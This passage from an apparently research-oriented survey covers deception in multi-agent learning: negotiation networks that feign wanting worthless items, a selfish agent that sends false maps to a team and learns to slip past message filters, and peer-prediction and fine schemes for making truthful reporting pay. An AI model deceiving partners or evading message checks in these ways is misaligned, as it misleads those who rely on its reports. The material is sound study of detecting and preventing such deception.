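Neither method rewarded deception, but Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which the negotiators pretended to want something worthless to them and later gave it up as a concession. In one example, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats were worth points to the network, at 5 each. It offered its human partner the ball and asked for the hats and books. The partner refused. The network then offered the books as well, and the partner agreed. The network scored all 10 of its possible points, and the partner scored 6.

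The first offer made the second look like a compromise, although the network had given up nothing it valued. If the partner accepted because it believed the network wanted the books, the first offer was a deceptive message. If the partner had known the truth, it might have held out for one of the hats, which would have given the network 5 points and the partner 8. The partner still did better than with no deal, so the deception wasn't manipulation in the sense used here.

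The evidence for deception is limited because the researchers did not count how often it happened, test what the partners believed, or compare scores with and without it. Asking for everything is also a natural opening bid for a negotiator that loses nothing by asking. But the planning method shows how deceptive behaviour can arise from the goal alone. The people in the training data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitates them is unlikely to send a deceptive message. An agent that plans will still send one if the simulated conversations that follow it end in more points.

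Another misleading behavior had a similar origin. The network that combined both methods sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human data, messages that began this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, and partners rarely bargained further. The researchers suggest that the network had therefore learned to predict that such an offer would succeed.

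The table shows how far the methods paid off. Scores are out of 10, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Negotiator | Own and partner's score against the imitation model | Own and partner's score against people | Deals reached with people | Own score in completed deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
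| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The combination of methods scored much higher against the imitation model, whose own score fell from 5.5 to 4.2. With people, the trained negotiators also scored higher in completed deals, and Lewis and colleagues present these results as a similar success. But people walked away from more than four in ten negotiations with the toughest version, even though this left them with nothing. Counting failed deals, that version scored 4.6, slightly below the network that only imitated people. Reinforcement learning alone scored 4.3, and only planning without reinforcement learning improved the overall score.

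Part of this difference arose because the imitation model was a fixed partner. It could not learn to discount the network's messages or to stop negotiating when the network persisted, so repeating a demand in different words often worked. People were less tolerant, but their refusals protected them only partly, because refusing a deal also meant losing their own share. They scored 4.2 on average against the toughest negotiator, compared with 5.8 against the imitation model and 6.0 against each other.

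## One selfish agent among agents trained to cooperate

The toughest negotiators in Lewis and colleagues' experiment did well only against a partner that could not learn to discount their messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a whole team with the same limitation. They trained a group of agents to cooperate by sharing messages, then retrained one member to pursue its own reward while the others no longer learned.

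### How one member learned to steer the others

Each agent sees only part of a grid. A neural network converts this view into a list of numbers, which the agent sends as a message to every agent within range. A graph neural network treats the agents as points and links those within range of each other. It combines the messages that reach each agent and can relay them over several links. The result determines the agent's next move. In the first stage, all the agents use identical networks and are trained to increase the sum of their rewards.

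In the second stage, training changes only the selfish agent's networks, in the direction

g = E[ Σ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · A ]

The sum runs over all agents j, and πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given the team's observations z. ∇ is the change in the selfish agent's networks that would raise this probability fastest, and A is how much better the selfish agent did than expected. So if a teammate's action leaves the selfish agent better off than expected, training adjusts the selfish agent's messages to make that action more likely. Unlike the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, this rule reinforces influence only when it benefits the sender, but neither depends on whether the messages are true.

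Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks:

- In coverage, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40 per cent of them blocked. An agent earns 1 for entering a cell that no agent has entered before. It keeps a record only of its own visits, so it needs messages to know where the others have been.
- Split coverage adds a wall with a single gap. The agents start on one side, and only cells on the other side earn a reward.
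- In path planning, 16 agents move around a small warehouse. Each earns 1 for every time step it spends on its own goal cell. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, and they can't see each other.

The table gives average rewards per agent over 100 test episodes.

| Agents | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
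| Selfish agent that can send messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Its teammates | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Selfish agent that cannot send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Its teammates | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Selfish agent after the team adapted | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Its teammates | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Blumenkamp and Prorok report that the selfish agent earned 128, 229 and 112 per cent more reward when it could send messages than when it couldn't. It earned 55, 72 and 30 per cent more than an ordinary member of the cooperative team. Its teammates lost about a third of their previous reward in the coverage tasks and more than two-thirds in path planning. They also did worse than a team without messages, so the selfish agent was manipulating them. When it couldn't send messages, it earned less than its teammates, so its advantage came from its messages rather than from moving more greedily.

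### What the messages contained

The researchers trained another network, the interpreter, to reconstruct an agent's view from its message, using only messages from cooperative agents. Given new messages from those agents, it recovered roughly where each one had been. The selfish agent's messages decoded to false maps in the coverage tasks and to a false goal in path planning.

The selfish agent's messages were deceptive, because its teammates still read them by the old code and were misled. A second interpreter, trained on the combined messages inside each receiver, showed that the teammates' estimates of which cells the team had covered became wrong when the selfish agent could send messages. Poor reconstruction alone would not have shown deception, since the selfish agent could have switched to a different code.

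A selfish agent gained from deception only when it was competing with the others for something, as with the robots crowding around the food. In a further test, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent in one half of a divided grid and its teammates in the other, but left the communication channel open. Its messages made no difference to anyone's reward.

The teammates were easy to deceive because every message they received in training came from an agent that shared their goal. Checking messages before acting on them would have earned no extra reward, so they had no incentive to learn to do it. The team's high score with honest messages was evidence of a good communication code, but it did not show what would happen when a sender had a different goal.

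### When the team could adapt

Blumenkamp and Prorok then kept the selfish agent fixed and let its teammates continue training. The teammates recovered nearly all their losses, as the last row of the table shows. The selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned when it couldn't send messages.

In two of the tasks, the teammates probably achieved this while still using each other's messages. They earned 50.8 in split coverage, compared with 38.9 for a team without messages, and 27.1 in path planning, compared with 22.4. In ordinary coverage, they earned slightly less than a team without messages, so we can't tell whether they were ignoring all messages, including each other's.

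It is less clear how the team told the selfish agent's messages from honest ones. Plausibly the messages looked different, which would also explain why the interpreter read them poorly. In that case the team had learned to recognize one particular selfish agent. Each side adapted only once, to a fixed opponent, and the experiment did not train a new selfish agent against the adapted team.

### A buyer and a seller that anticipate each other

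The adapted team became cautious only after suffering losses, but agents that can reason about their partner may become cautious beforehand. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models this with a buyer and a seller.

The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, receiving the fruit's value minus the distance walked. The seller knows both distances and sees the choice, but doesn't know how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each, and the buyer buys one. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer's first choice serves as a message, but it isn't cheap talk, because walking reduces the buyer's payoff.

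Alon and colleagues built a series of agents, each of which assumes that its partner reasons exactly one step less than it does:

1. A naive buyer considers only the fruit in front of it. Apart from some randomness, it takes the apple whenever the apple's value exceeds its distance.
2. A trusting seller works backwards from this rule. If the buyer walks 8 steps for the apple, the apple must be worth at least 8 to it, so the seller charges just under 8.
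3. A strategic buyer simulates the trusting seller before choosing. If the apple is very close, it takes the apple even if it much prefers oranges, so that the seller won't charge a high price for the orange. If the apple is 7 steps away, it usually takes it only when the apple is worth more than about 7.5, which makes the seller underestimate how much it likes apples.
4. A sceptical seller simulates the strategic buyer. It knows that this buyer would take a very close apple whatever its tastes, so it learns nothing from that choice and leaves its beliefs unchanged. But if the buyer passes a nearby orange for a distant apple, the seller treats this as strong evidence that it likes apples.
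5. A still more sophisticated buyer simulates the sceptical seller and finds little room for new tricks. It mostly behaves like the strategic buyer, because revealing its favourite fruit would lead to a very high price.

A simplified example without randomness shows why the disguise in step 3 helps the agent using it. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5.

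| First choice | Payoff from first fruit | Later price of the orange | Payoff from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, as a naive buyer would choose | 0.5 | About 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Apple, as a disguise | −0.5 | About 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Under the same simplification, if all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, a naive buyer's choice carries 1 bit of information when both fruits are 5 steps away and 0.47 bits when the apple is 1 step away. In the second case, the strategic buyer always takes the apple, so its choice carries no information. When the apple is 7 steps away, the naive buyer's choice carries 0.88 bits and the strategic buyer's carries 0.81, a much smaller loss. The buyers in the study sometimes choose at random, which lowers these amounts, but they also conceal the most when one fruit is close.

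Communication therefore ends in some situations and survives in others. Where it ends, scepticism can't bring it back. The sceptical seller in the example has stopped drawing wrong conclusions, but it would still charge about 5 for the orange because it no longer has any way to find out that the buyer would pay 9.

Neither agent gets a reward for deceiving or doubting the other. Alon and colleagues stress that the ability to reason about others leads to deception only when the agents' interests also conflict. The selfish agent in the grid shows that deception doesn't require such reasoning. It had no explicit model of what its teammates believed, but its training could use calculations of how each message would change their moves, which served the same purpose.

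### Whether wary receivers still communicate

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, tried to protect the team in the coverage task without training it against any particular deceiver. Nearby agents see overlapping parts of the grid, so their messages should agree. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how these messages are normally related. Each receiver uses this model to estimate the probability that a neighbour is truthful, and weights that neighbour's message accordingly.

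They tested this filter against a selfish agent that trained without it and another that trained against it. They also tried a simpler filter, which takes the median of the incoming messages instead of their sum. The first two columns of figures show the share of the grid covered after 345 steps, and the last shows the share that all six agents had covered after 58 steps.

| Selfish agent | Receivers | Covered by the selfish agent | Covered by an average teammate | Covered by all agents after 58 steps |
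|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filter | – | 16.4% | 71.9% |
| None | Filter | – | 16.4% | 70.4% |
| None | Median filter | – | 16.4% | 50.9% |
| None | No messages | – | 16.3% | 45.9% |
| Trained without the filter | No filter | 43.1% | 10.0% | 44.5% |
| Trained without the filter | Filter | 13.6% | 17.0% | 64.9% |
| Trained against the filter | Filter | 31.0% | 13.4% | 56.5% |

The filter barely reduced an honest team's performance, and it stopped the selfish agent that had trained without it. The selfish agent that had trained against the filter still covered more than twice as much as an average teammate. But the team did better than with an unfiltered deceiver, because messages must resemble honest ones to get past the filter, which limits the harm they can do. Part of the improvement may come from the training method, which also penalized this agent for messages that differed too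 much from honest ones.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can reliably catch every deceiver while leaving honest teams unaffected, since a capable deceiver can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They propose judging a filter by how much damage the strongest attack can still do. The median filter instead fails because it discards most of the honest messages too, leaving the team only slightly better off than without a channel. Still, losing messages can be safer than trusting deceptive ones. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) notes that a lost message only withholds information, whereas a manipulated one can also distort how the receiver interprets later messages.

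Guarantees against deceivers have a similar drawback, because each choice can use only a few messages. In the method from *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), a receiver chooses actions from small subsets of its messages and combines them, so that a few malicious senders can't control the result. With 3 malicious agents out of 30, the guarantee holds only if each subset contains at most 5 of the 29 incoming messages. If the receiver can remove one malicious message beforehand, the limit rises to 8.

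Receivers can also compare what a sender reports with what it does. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, had each receiver work out what it would do if it had seen what the sender reported, and trust the sender less if the sender acted differently. This worked about as well as a message filter in the coverage task and required no extra training. However, receivers must be able to observe the sender's actions and know how a cooperative agent would behave, and a sender could still tell lies that fit its actions.

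Piazza and Behzadan also found that a message filter became ineffective once the team had changed its own messages in adapting to the selfish agent. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) observes that filters usually don't change the team's communication code. Further training can change it, so a designer who combines the two may have to refit the filter each time the code changes.

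In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), receivers learn to estimate a message's reliability from data in which some messages are random and others are designed to mislead, but they may still be unprepared for a different kind of deceiver. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) makes the same point about agents that train only with copies of themselves and then do badly with strangers. A designer should therefore test wary receivers against selfish agents newly trained to exploit them, and also with unfamiliar honest partners, to check that the receivers still act on honest messages.

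A receiver may not need to understand a deception to resist it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bargaining game in which a sender repeatedly offers to split some money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. A sophisticated sender opens with a generous offer so that it seems to be making offers at random, then offers very little. The receiver accepts because it believes the sender is random and that refusing won't change later offers. The researchers gave the receiver an alarm that goes off if the offers or its own earnings differ too much from what it expects, after which it refuses everything. Senders that could foresee this made better and more varied offers, which narrowed the gap between their earnings and the receiver's. But when the alarm was too sensitive, it also went off with senders whose offers really were random, and the receiver earned less.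 In simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, agents that reasoned too deeply about a straightforward partner also lost reward because they suspected trickery where there was none.

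## Scoring and fining reports so that truth pays

Wary receivers can limit the damage from false messages, but their caution gives a selfish sender little reason to describe the world accurately. A designer can create that reason by rewarding accurate reports or penalizing false ones. Both methods are fairly simple if someone eventually observes the truth, but much harder otherwise.

### Paying for a stated belief

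Paying an agent the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs encourages it to exaggerate. Suppose an agent believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. If it reports q, it earns q if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't. An honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but a report of 1 earns 0.7 on average.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's true belief gives the highest expected score. The best-known example is the logarithmic rule, which pays log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is p expects

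S(q) = p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at p and negative above it. The agent therefore gets its highest expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. If its belief is 0.7, it expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 0.7, −0.69 from reporting 0.5 and −0.76 from reporting 0.9. A report of 1 risks an infinite loss, because log 0 is minus infinity.

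The rule works only if someone sees whether it rained. Agents that share a partly hidden environment often report things that nobody else will check, so the designer can only compare their reports with each other.

### Using one report to predict another

The simplest scheme for comparing reports rewards agents for agreeing. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two agents each earn 1 if their reports match and lose 1 if they don't. A truthful agent can expect to earn 0.54, a lazy one 0 and a lying one −0.74. This works as long as an agent that sees something can assume the other probably saw the same thing.

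Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed that paying buyers when their reports agree can reward lying. In their example, half of all products are high quality and half are low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85 per cent of high-quality products and 45 per cent of low-quality ones. After a bad experience, a buyer should conclude that the product is probably low quality, but that the next buyer still has a 54 per cent chance of a good experience. A buyer who is paid for matching the next buyer's honest report therefore does better to report a good experience.

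Their alternative, peer prediction, pays for a report by how well it predicts what another agent reports. It works as follows:

1. A centre that collects the reports knows how common each quality is and how often each leads to a good experience.
2. Each buyer reports only whether its experience was good or bad.
3. From this report, the centre calculates the probability that another buyer, the reference rater, will report a good experience. The probability is 0.71 after a good report and 0.54 after a bad one.
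4. The centre then looks at the reference rater's actual report and pays the first buyer the logarithm of the probability it had calculated for that report.

| First buyer's report | Payment if the reference rater reports good | Payment if the reference rater reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the reference rater is honest, a buyer who had a bad experience expects a payment of −0.69 for reporting it truthfully and about −0.75 for falsely reporting a good one. Honesty is also best after a good experience, so honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. The centre can add a constant to all payments so that nobody has to pay to take part.

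The margin in favour of honesty is small. If a rater who was the seller's friend gained 1 from giving a favourable report, the centre would have to multiply every payment by roughly 15 to make honesty worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that scaling up payments can outweigh any conflict of interest whose size is known. With at least three raters, the centre can also balance its budget by reducing each rater's payment by the score of another rater, chosen so that the first cannot influence that score.

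The centre has to know the probabilities in the first step, and the raters have to agree with them. A rater with private reasons to expect the reference rater's answer to differ from the centre's prediction may misreport to bring that prediction closer to the rater's own.

### Equilibria in which nobody reports anything

Honest reporting is a buyer's best reply only when the other buyers are honest. Suppose every buyer reports a good experience regardless of what happened. The table shows that a buyer then earns −0.34 by doing the same and −0.62 by reporting a bad experience, so nobody has a reason to change. The reports carry no information, yet each buyer earns more than the −0.63 it would average if everyone were honest. Everyone reporting a bad experience is also an equilibrium, in which each buyer earns −0.77. Both equilibria are forms of babbling, though here the centre pays for the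 uninformative reports.

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) found that truth-telling typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium of the original method. For signals with two values, they showed how to choose and adjust the scoring rule to make it the best-paid one. Balancing the budget also removes the extra pay buyers get when they all report "good", since each buyer's score then cancels against another's. But all reporting "good" is still an equilibrium, because no buyer can change the score that the centre subtracts from their own.

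Two other kinds of equilibrium are harder to remove. In the first, agents base their reports on a superficial feature they all see alike, such as an essay's length instead of its quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that under several peer-prediction rules this can reward everyone more than careful honest judgement, because honest judgements are noisier and so agree less. In the second, agents swap the labels, reporting good for bad and bad for good. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of methods that aren't given the probabilities in advance, truth can never earn a strictly higher reward than every such relabelling. Swapped labels don't harm a receiver that learns the code, but they would mislead a person who took the words literally.

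So it matters which equilibrium agents reach. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies agents who have finely graded impressions but may report only "high" or "low", and who are paid for agreeing. It finds that the uninformative equilibria are stable, and that agents near an informative one tend to drift away until they all say the same thing. People may not find the honest equilibrium either. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments, although nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

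### Truthful Self-Play

*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) uses peer prediction to train neural networks that communicate. Each agent forms an internal state from its observations, sends a message, combines the messages it receives with its own state, and acts. A message counts as truthful if it equals the sender's internal state.

Ohsawa gives two reasons not to deduct reward for dishonesty using a formula that measures how uncertain the agents are about the environment and how far their beliefs differ. First, the deduction would change the total reward, so the agents would no longer be training for the original task alone. Second, the formula contains the agents' internal beliefs, which the designer can't observe. Relying on the agents to report those beliefs would assume the honesty that the deduction is meant to produce.

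Truthful Self-Play uses the receivers' actions instead. When agent i sends message zᵢ and agent j takes action aⱼ, the score is

ℓ = log π(aⱼ | zᵢ)

where π(aⱼ | zᵢ) is the probability that the agents' shared network would give to that action on the basis of the message alone. A message that makes the action 90 per cent likely scores −0.11, and one that makes it 50 per cent likely scores −0.69. The method then subtracts the average score from each agent's own. If three agents score −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, for instance, they receive 0.3, 0 and −0.3. These transfers sum to zero, so they change how the agents fare relative to each other without changing the group's total. A weight β sets how strongly they affect training.

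A small game in the paper's appendix shows when this makes honesty the better strategy. Two agents try to name a hidden bit. Each sees the bit with probability λ, and they exchange messages before answering. If both are right, each earns c. If only one is right, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. When c is less than 1, an agent that knows the bit gains 1 − c by misleading a partner that doesn't.

In this game, a sender pays its partner β whenever the partner's action contradicts its message. A partner that has seen the bit ignores a lie and contradicts it. But a partner that hasn't seen the bit acts on the lie and so appears to confirm it. Lying therefore gains (1 − λ)(1 − c) and costs λβ on average, and honesty is better only if

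β > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ

With c = 0.5, the weight must exceed 0.5 when each agent sees the bit half the time, and 4.5 when each sees it one time in ten. So the transfers must be largest where receivers depend most on what they hear. Like a reward for influence, the score is as high for a lie the receiver believes as for the truth, so the method relies on some receivers knowing enough to disagree.

### Better scores and more truthful messages

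Ohsawa tested the method on three kinds of task:

- In predator-prey, agents with limited vision search a grid for prey. They lose 0.05 at every step until they find it, then divide a reward of 1 with the others that have reached it, so each has some reason to keep the others away.
- In traffic junction, cars with limited vision must cross without colliding. Each loses reward for time spent and 1 for any collision it is involved in.
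- In the video game StarCraft, ten medics search for an enemy medic, or ten marines fight three stronger opponents.

The table compares ordinary training with Truthful Self-Play for IC3Net, an existing network whose agents can choose when to withhold messages. All the rewards are negative, and the table shows their size, so lower is better. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the standard deviation.

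| Task | Ordinary training | Truthful Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 3 agents | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Predator-prey, 5 agents | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Traffic, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
| Traffic, 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 |
| Traffic, 20 cars | 216.31 ± 131.7 | 132.60 ± 17.91 |
| StarCraft search | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft combat | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

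Truthful Self-Play did better on every task, but each method had only three runs per task, and several differences are too small to rely on. In predator-prey with five agents and traffic with five cars, the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Ohsawa also chose the best of four values of β and did not tune the other settings, which gives the new method a slight advantage.

Better scores don't show that the messages became truthful. The transfers reward a sender for messages that relate to what others do, which could help agents that seldom used the channel before, as the signalling and listening objectives did. In StarCraft, IC3Net did worse under ordinary training than CommNet, an older network without the option to withhold messages, which suggests that too little communication was part of its problem. In traffic, a collision hurts both cars, so lying would often be pointless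 anyway. The only direct evidence is a plot from predator-prey with three agents, in which agents sent their true internal state in a larger share of steps with the transfers than without them. Predators have a motive to mislead, so the test is relevant, but it covers only one small task.

The argument that the method converges to the best outcome needs three conditions that many environments don't meet. Ohsawa nevertheless describes this convergence as "theoretically guaranteed for arbitrary policies and environments".

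All the agents share one set of network weights. The score depends on how the network would act on the sender's message, which makes sense only if the receiver would act the same way. Agents from different developers would need another way to work out what a message implies.

The shared weights also give the agents the common prior that peer prediction needs, because copies of one network have the same expectations about how agents behave. Agents trained differently may not share those expectations.

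Finally, the rewards must be symmetric, so that they stay the same if the agents swap places. Predators chasing the same prey meet this condition, but a buyer and a seller don't, and neither do Crawford and Sobel's sender and receiver, because the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. The condition would also fail for the selfish agent that Blumenkamp and Prorok placed in a cooperative team, and that agent's training would leave out the transfers anyway.

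The proof also assumes that different internal states lead to different actions. If each agent took the same action in every state, any message would predict that action perfectly, and the transfers would give no agent a reason to send true messages. Only the task's own reward prevents this, because agents that behave this way earn less of it.

### Which learners end up telling the truth

A common standard for a learning algorithm is no regret, which means that over many rounds its average reward approaches what the best single strategy would have earned against the same partner. Two learners that meet this standard will not necessarily become truthful, even under a good payment rule.

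Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, proved that learners who meet the no-regret standard need not learn to report truthfully. Suppose Bob's reports have nothing to do with what he sees. Alice can't predict them any better by using her own observations, so she has nothing to regret if she ignores those observations too. If she does, Bob has nothing to regret either. They construct such a pair of no-regret learners for any rule that bases each payment on a limited number of recent reports.

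More can be proved about a narrower class of learners under a payment rule called Correlated Agreement. In every round, Alice and Bob each see a new bit, and their bits tend to match. Alice gains 1 if her report matches Bob's and loses 1 if it matches Bob's report from the previous round. Bob is paid the same way. Because the previous report was about a different bit, the deduction cancels the reward expected from chance agreement.

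This solves the problem of the buyer with an unusual bad experience. If each round concerns a new product and the other buyer is honest, a bad report matches that buyer's current report 46 per cent of the time and their previous report 35 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.11 on average. A false good report earns an average of 0.54 − 0.65, or −0.11. The centre doesn't need to know any of these probabilities.

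Constant reports earn nothing either. If Alice always reports 1, she gains whenever Bob reports 1 and loses the same amount a round later, so her total stays between −1 and 1. The next table shows average payments when both values are equally common and the two bits match 80 per cent of the time.

| Alice | Bob | Average payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | Reports truthfully | 0.3 |
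| Reports the opposite | Reports the opposite | 0.3 |
| Reports truthfully | Reports the opposite | −0.3 |
| Always gives the same report | Anything | 0 |

These learners choose among four strategies: report the truth, report the opposite, always report 1, or always report 0. They choose using only a running total of what each strategy would have earned. They must treat the strategies alike, favour higher totals, and almost always choose a strategy whose lead is large enough. In one familiar example, the learner picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the strategy's total and β here sets how strongly the learner favours the leader.

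Feng and colleagues proved that two such learners end up either both truthful or both reporting the opposite. The totals for truth and its opposite add up to zero, while those for constant reports stay near zero, so constant reports can never take over. If Alice leans towards truth and Bob towards the opposite, both lose until one of them changes. Once they happen to lean the same way, each earns more by continuing to do so, and that strategy's lead keeps growing. Which of the two conventions they reach depends on chance, much as it did when the urn learners invented a code.

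In November 2026, Feng and colleagues corrected the theorem after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the published version. The theorem now requires that the chance of choosing any strategy other than the leading one fall fast enough as the leading strategy's advantage grows, a condition that the exponential example meets. Their simulations add little support because the signal frequencies in the code broke one of the theorem's assumptions, and the convergence measure also counted pairs that had settled on the same constant report.

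The theorem covers two agents that each report one bit and care only about the payments. A sender that also gained from its partner's mistakes would need larger payments. It is still unknown whether a comparable rule exists for richer signals.

### Peer prediction for language models

Language models give answers with far more than two possible values, and experiments with them have moved ahead of this theory. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict another model's answer:

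score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

The second term serves the same purpose as the previous round in Correlated Agreement. An answer that every model always gives earns nothing once the expert has learned to predict it.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even with an expert of 0.135 billion parameters. A model asked to judge answers directly instead did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

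The models trained on a fixed set of 120,000 pairs of answers, so they could not adjust repeatedly to the score and learn, for example, to all repeat the same plausible error. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one, if all models share a prior. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models is large and varied enough. Neither result shows that models would stay honest if they kept learning.

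*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims that its method converges to honest judging. Several models judge whether an answer is correct, and a table counts how often each one's verdicts agree and disagree with another's. Each judge's reward is based on the table's determinant, which is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. A judge that always gives the same verdict makes the determinant zero and gets no reward. The method improved factual accuracy by more than 10 per cent over earlier methods. However, it keeps each judge close to a starting policy that the paper suggests should already be truthful. The convergence result is therefore better evidence that the method keeps honest judges honest than that it reforms dishonest ones.

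### Fines that depend on detection

A designer who can sometimes check reports against the truth may not need to compare them with each other. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* argues that the peer-prediction rules it examines need at least as many checks as a simple scheme that uses only the checks, if honesty is to be the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

The fine should then depend on how likely a check is to catch a lie. In the earlier example, a false request for help gained the sender 0.2, so if checks catch only half of all lies, the fine must exceed 0.4.

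*Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to 12 learning agents that trade electricity between homes with solar panels and batteries. Each agent bids a price and a quantity. The market is based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which chooses the trades with the highest total value and charges each participant for the value the others lose because it takes part. This makes honest bidding the best strategy. But finding the best trades can take too long on small devices, and an auction that only approximates them can make lying profitable.

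The study concludes that honest bidding is an equilibrium if

Π > (1 − α)C/ρ

- Π is the fine for a detected lie, which the agent pays in the same round.
- α is the share of the highest possible total value that the approximate auction is sure to achieve.
- C is the most that any one agent can add to or subtract from the total value.
- ρ is the probability that the operator detects a lie.

According to the study, an agent can gain at most (1 − α)C by lying, and its expected fine is ρΠ, where ρ is the probability that the lie is detected and Π is the fine. With α = 0.8 and C = 10, the maximum gain is 2. If the operator detects half of all lies (ρ = 0.5), the fine must be above 4 to deter them all. With a fine of 3, the expected fine is only 1.5, and some lies may still gain more than that. If detection is certain, any fine above 2 is enough.

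The agents learned by reinforcement, with fines deducted from their reward. Shao and colleagues kept the fine fixed, used perfect detection, and varied the quality of the auction. At α = 0.8 and above, more than 90 per cent of bids were truthful, within a small tolerance. At 0.6 and below, the agents consistently learned to misreport. The change came at around 0.7, where the results differed widely from run to run. In a borderline case, the agents still misreported under half the usual fine but reliably stopped under double the usual fine. The smallest fine that worked fell almost linearly as α rose, as the formula predicts. Shao and colleagues don't give the value of C, so readers can't check whether the change came at exactly the predicted point.

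The claim that a lie gains at most (1 − α)C also needs more support than its one-sentence proof. This kind of auction gives any increase in total value to the agent whose bid caused it, so an agent could profit if its false bid happened to lead an imperfect auction to much better trades overall. If the best total is 100 and honest bids yield 80, such a lie could gain as much as 20, ten times the stated limit. The simulated auction avoids this problem because it finds the best trades for the bids it receives and then scales them down. A real approximate auction might not avoid it, so its operator would do better to measure what lies can gain than to rely on the formula.

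The formula also leaves out mistaken fines. If the operator fines honest agents with probability f, only the difference ρ − f discourages lying. With f = 0.1 in the worked example, the fine would have to exceed 2/0.4, or 5, and honest agents would lose 0.5 a round on average. A wider tolerance reduces such mistakes but lets small lies go unpunished.

Outside a simulation, the hardest requirement to meet is detecting false reports. The simulated operator compares each bid with the electricity's true value to the agent, which is the private information the auction exists to collect. Fines suit claims that someone can audit at least occasionally, such as how much power a battery delivered. For beliefs and preferences that can't be audited, a designer can only compare one agent's report with another's.

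## Senders bound to a signalling policy

Payments and fines apply to a sender's reports one at a time. A designer can instead fix in advance the rule by which the sender turns what it sees into messages, and tell the receiver that rule. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Messages that would be worthless as cheap talk can become credible under a binding rule, but the sender may keep all of the benefit.

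### The professor's letters

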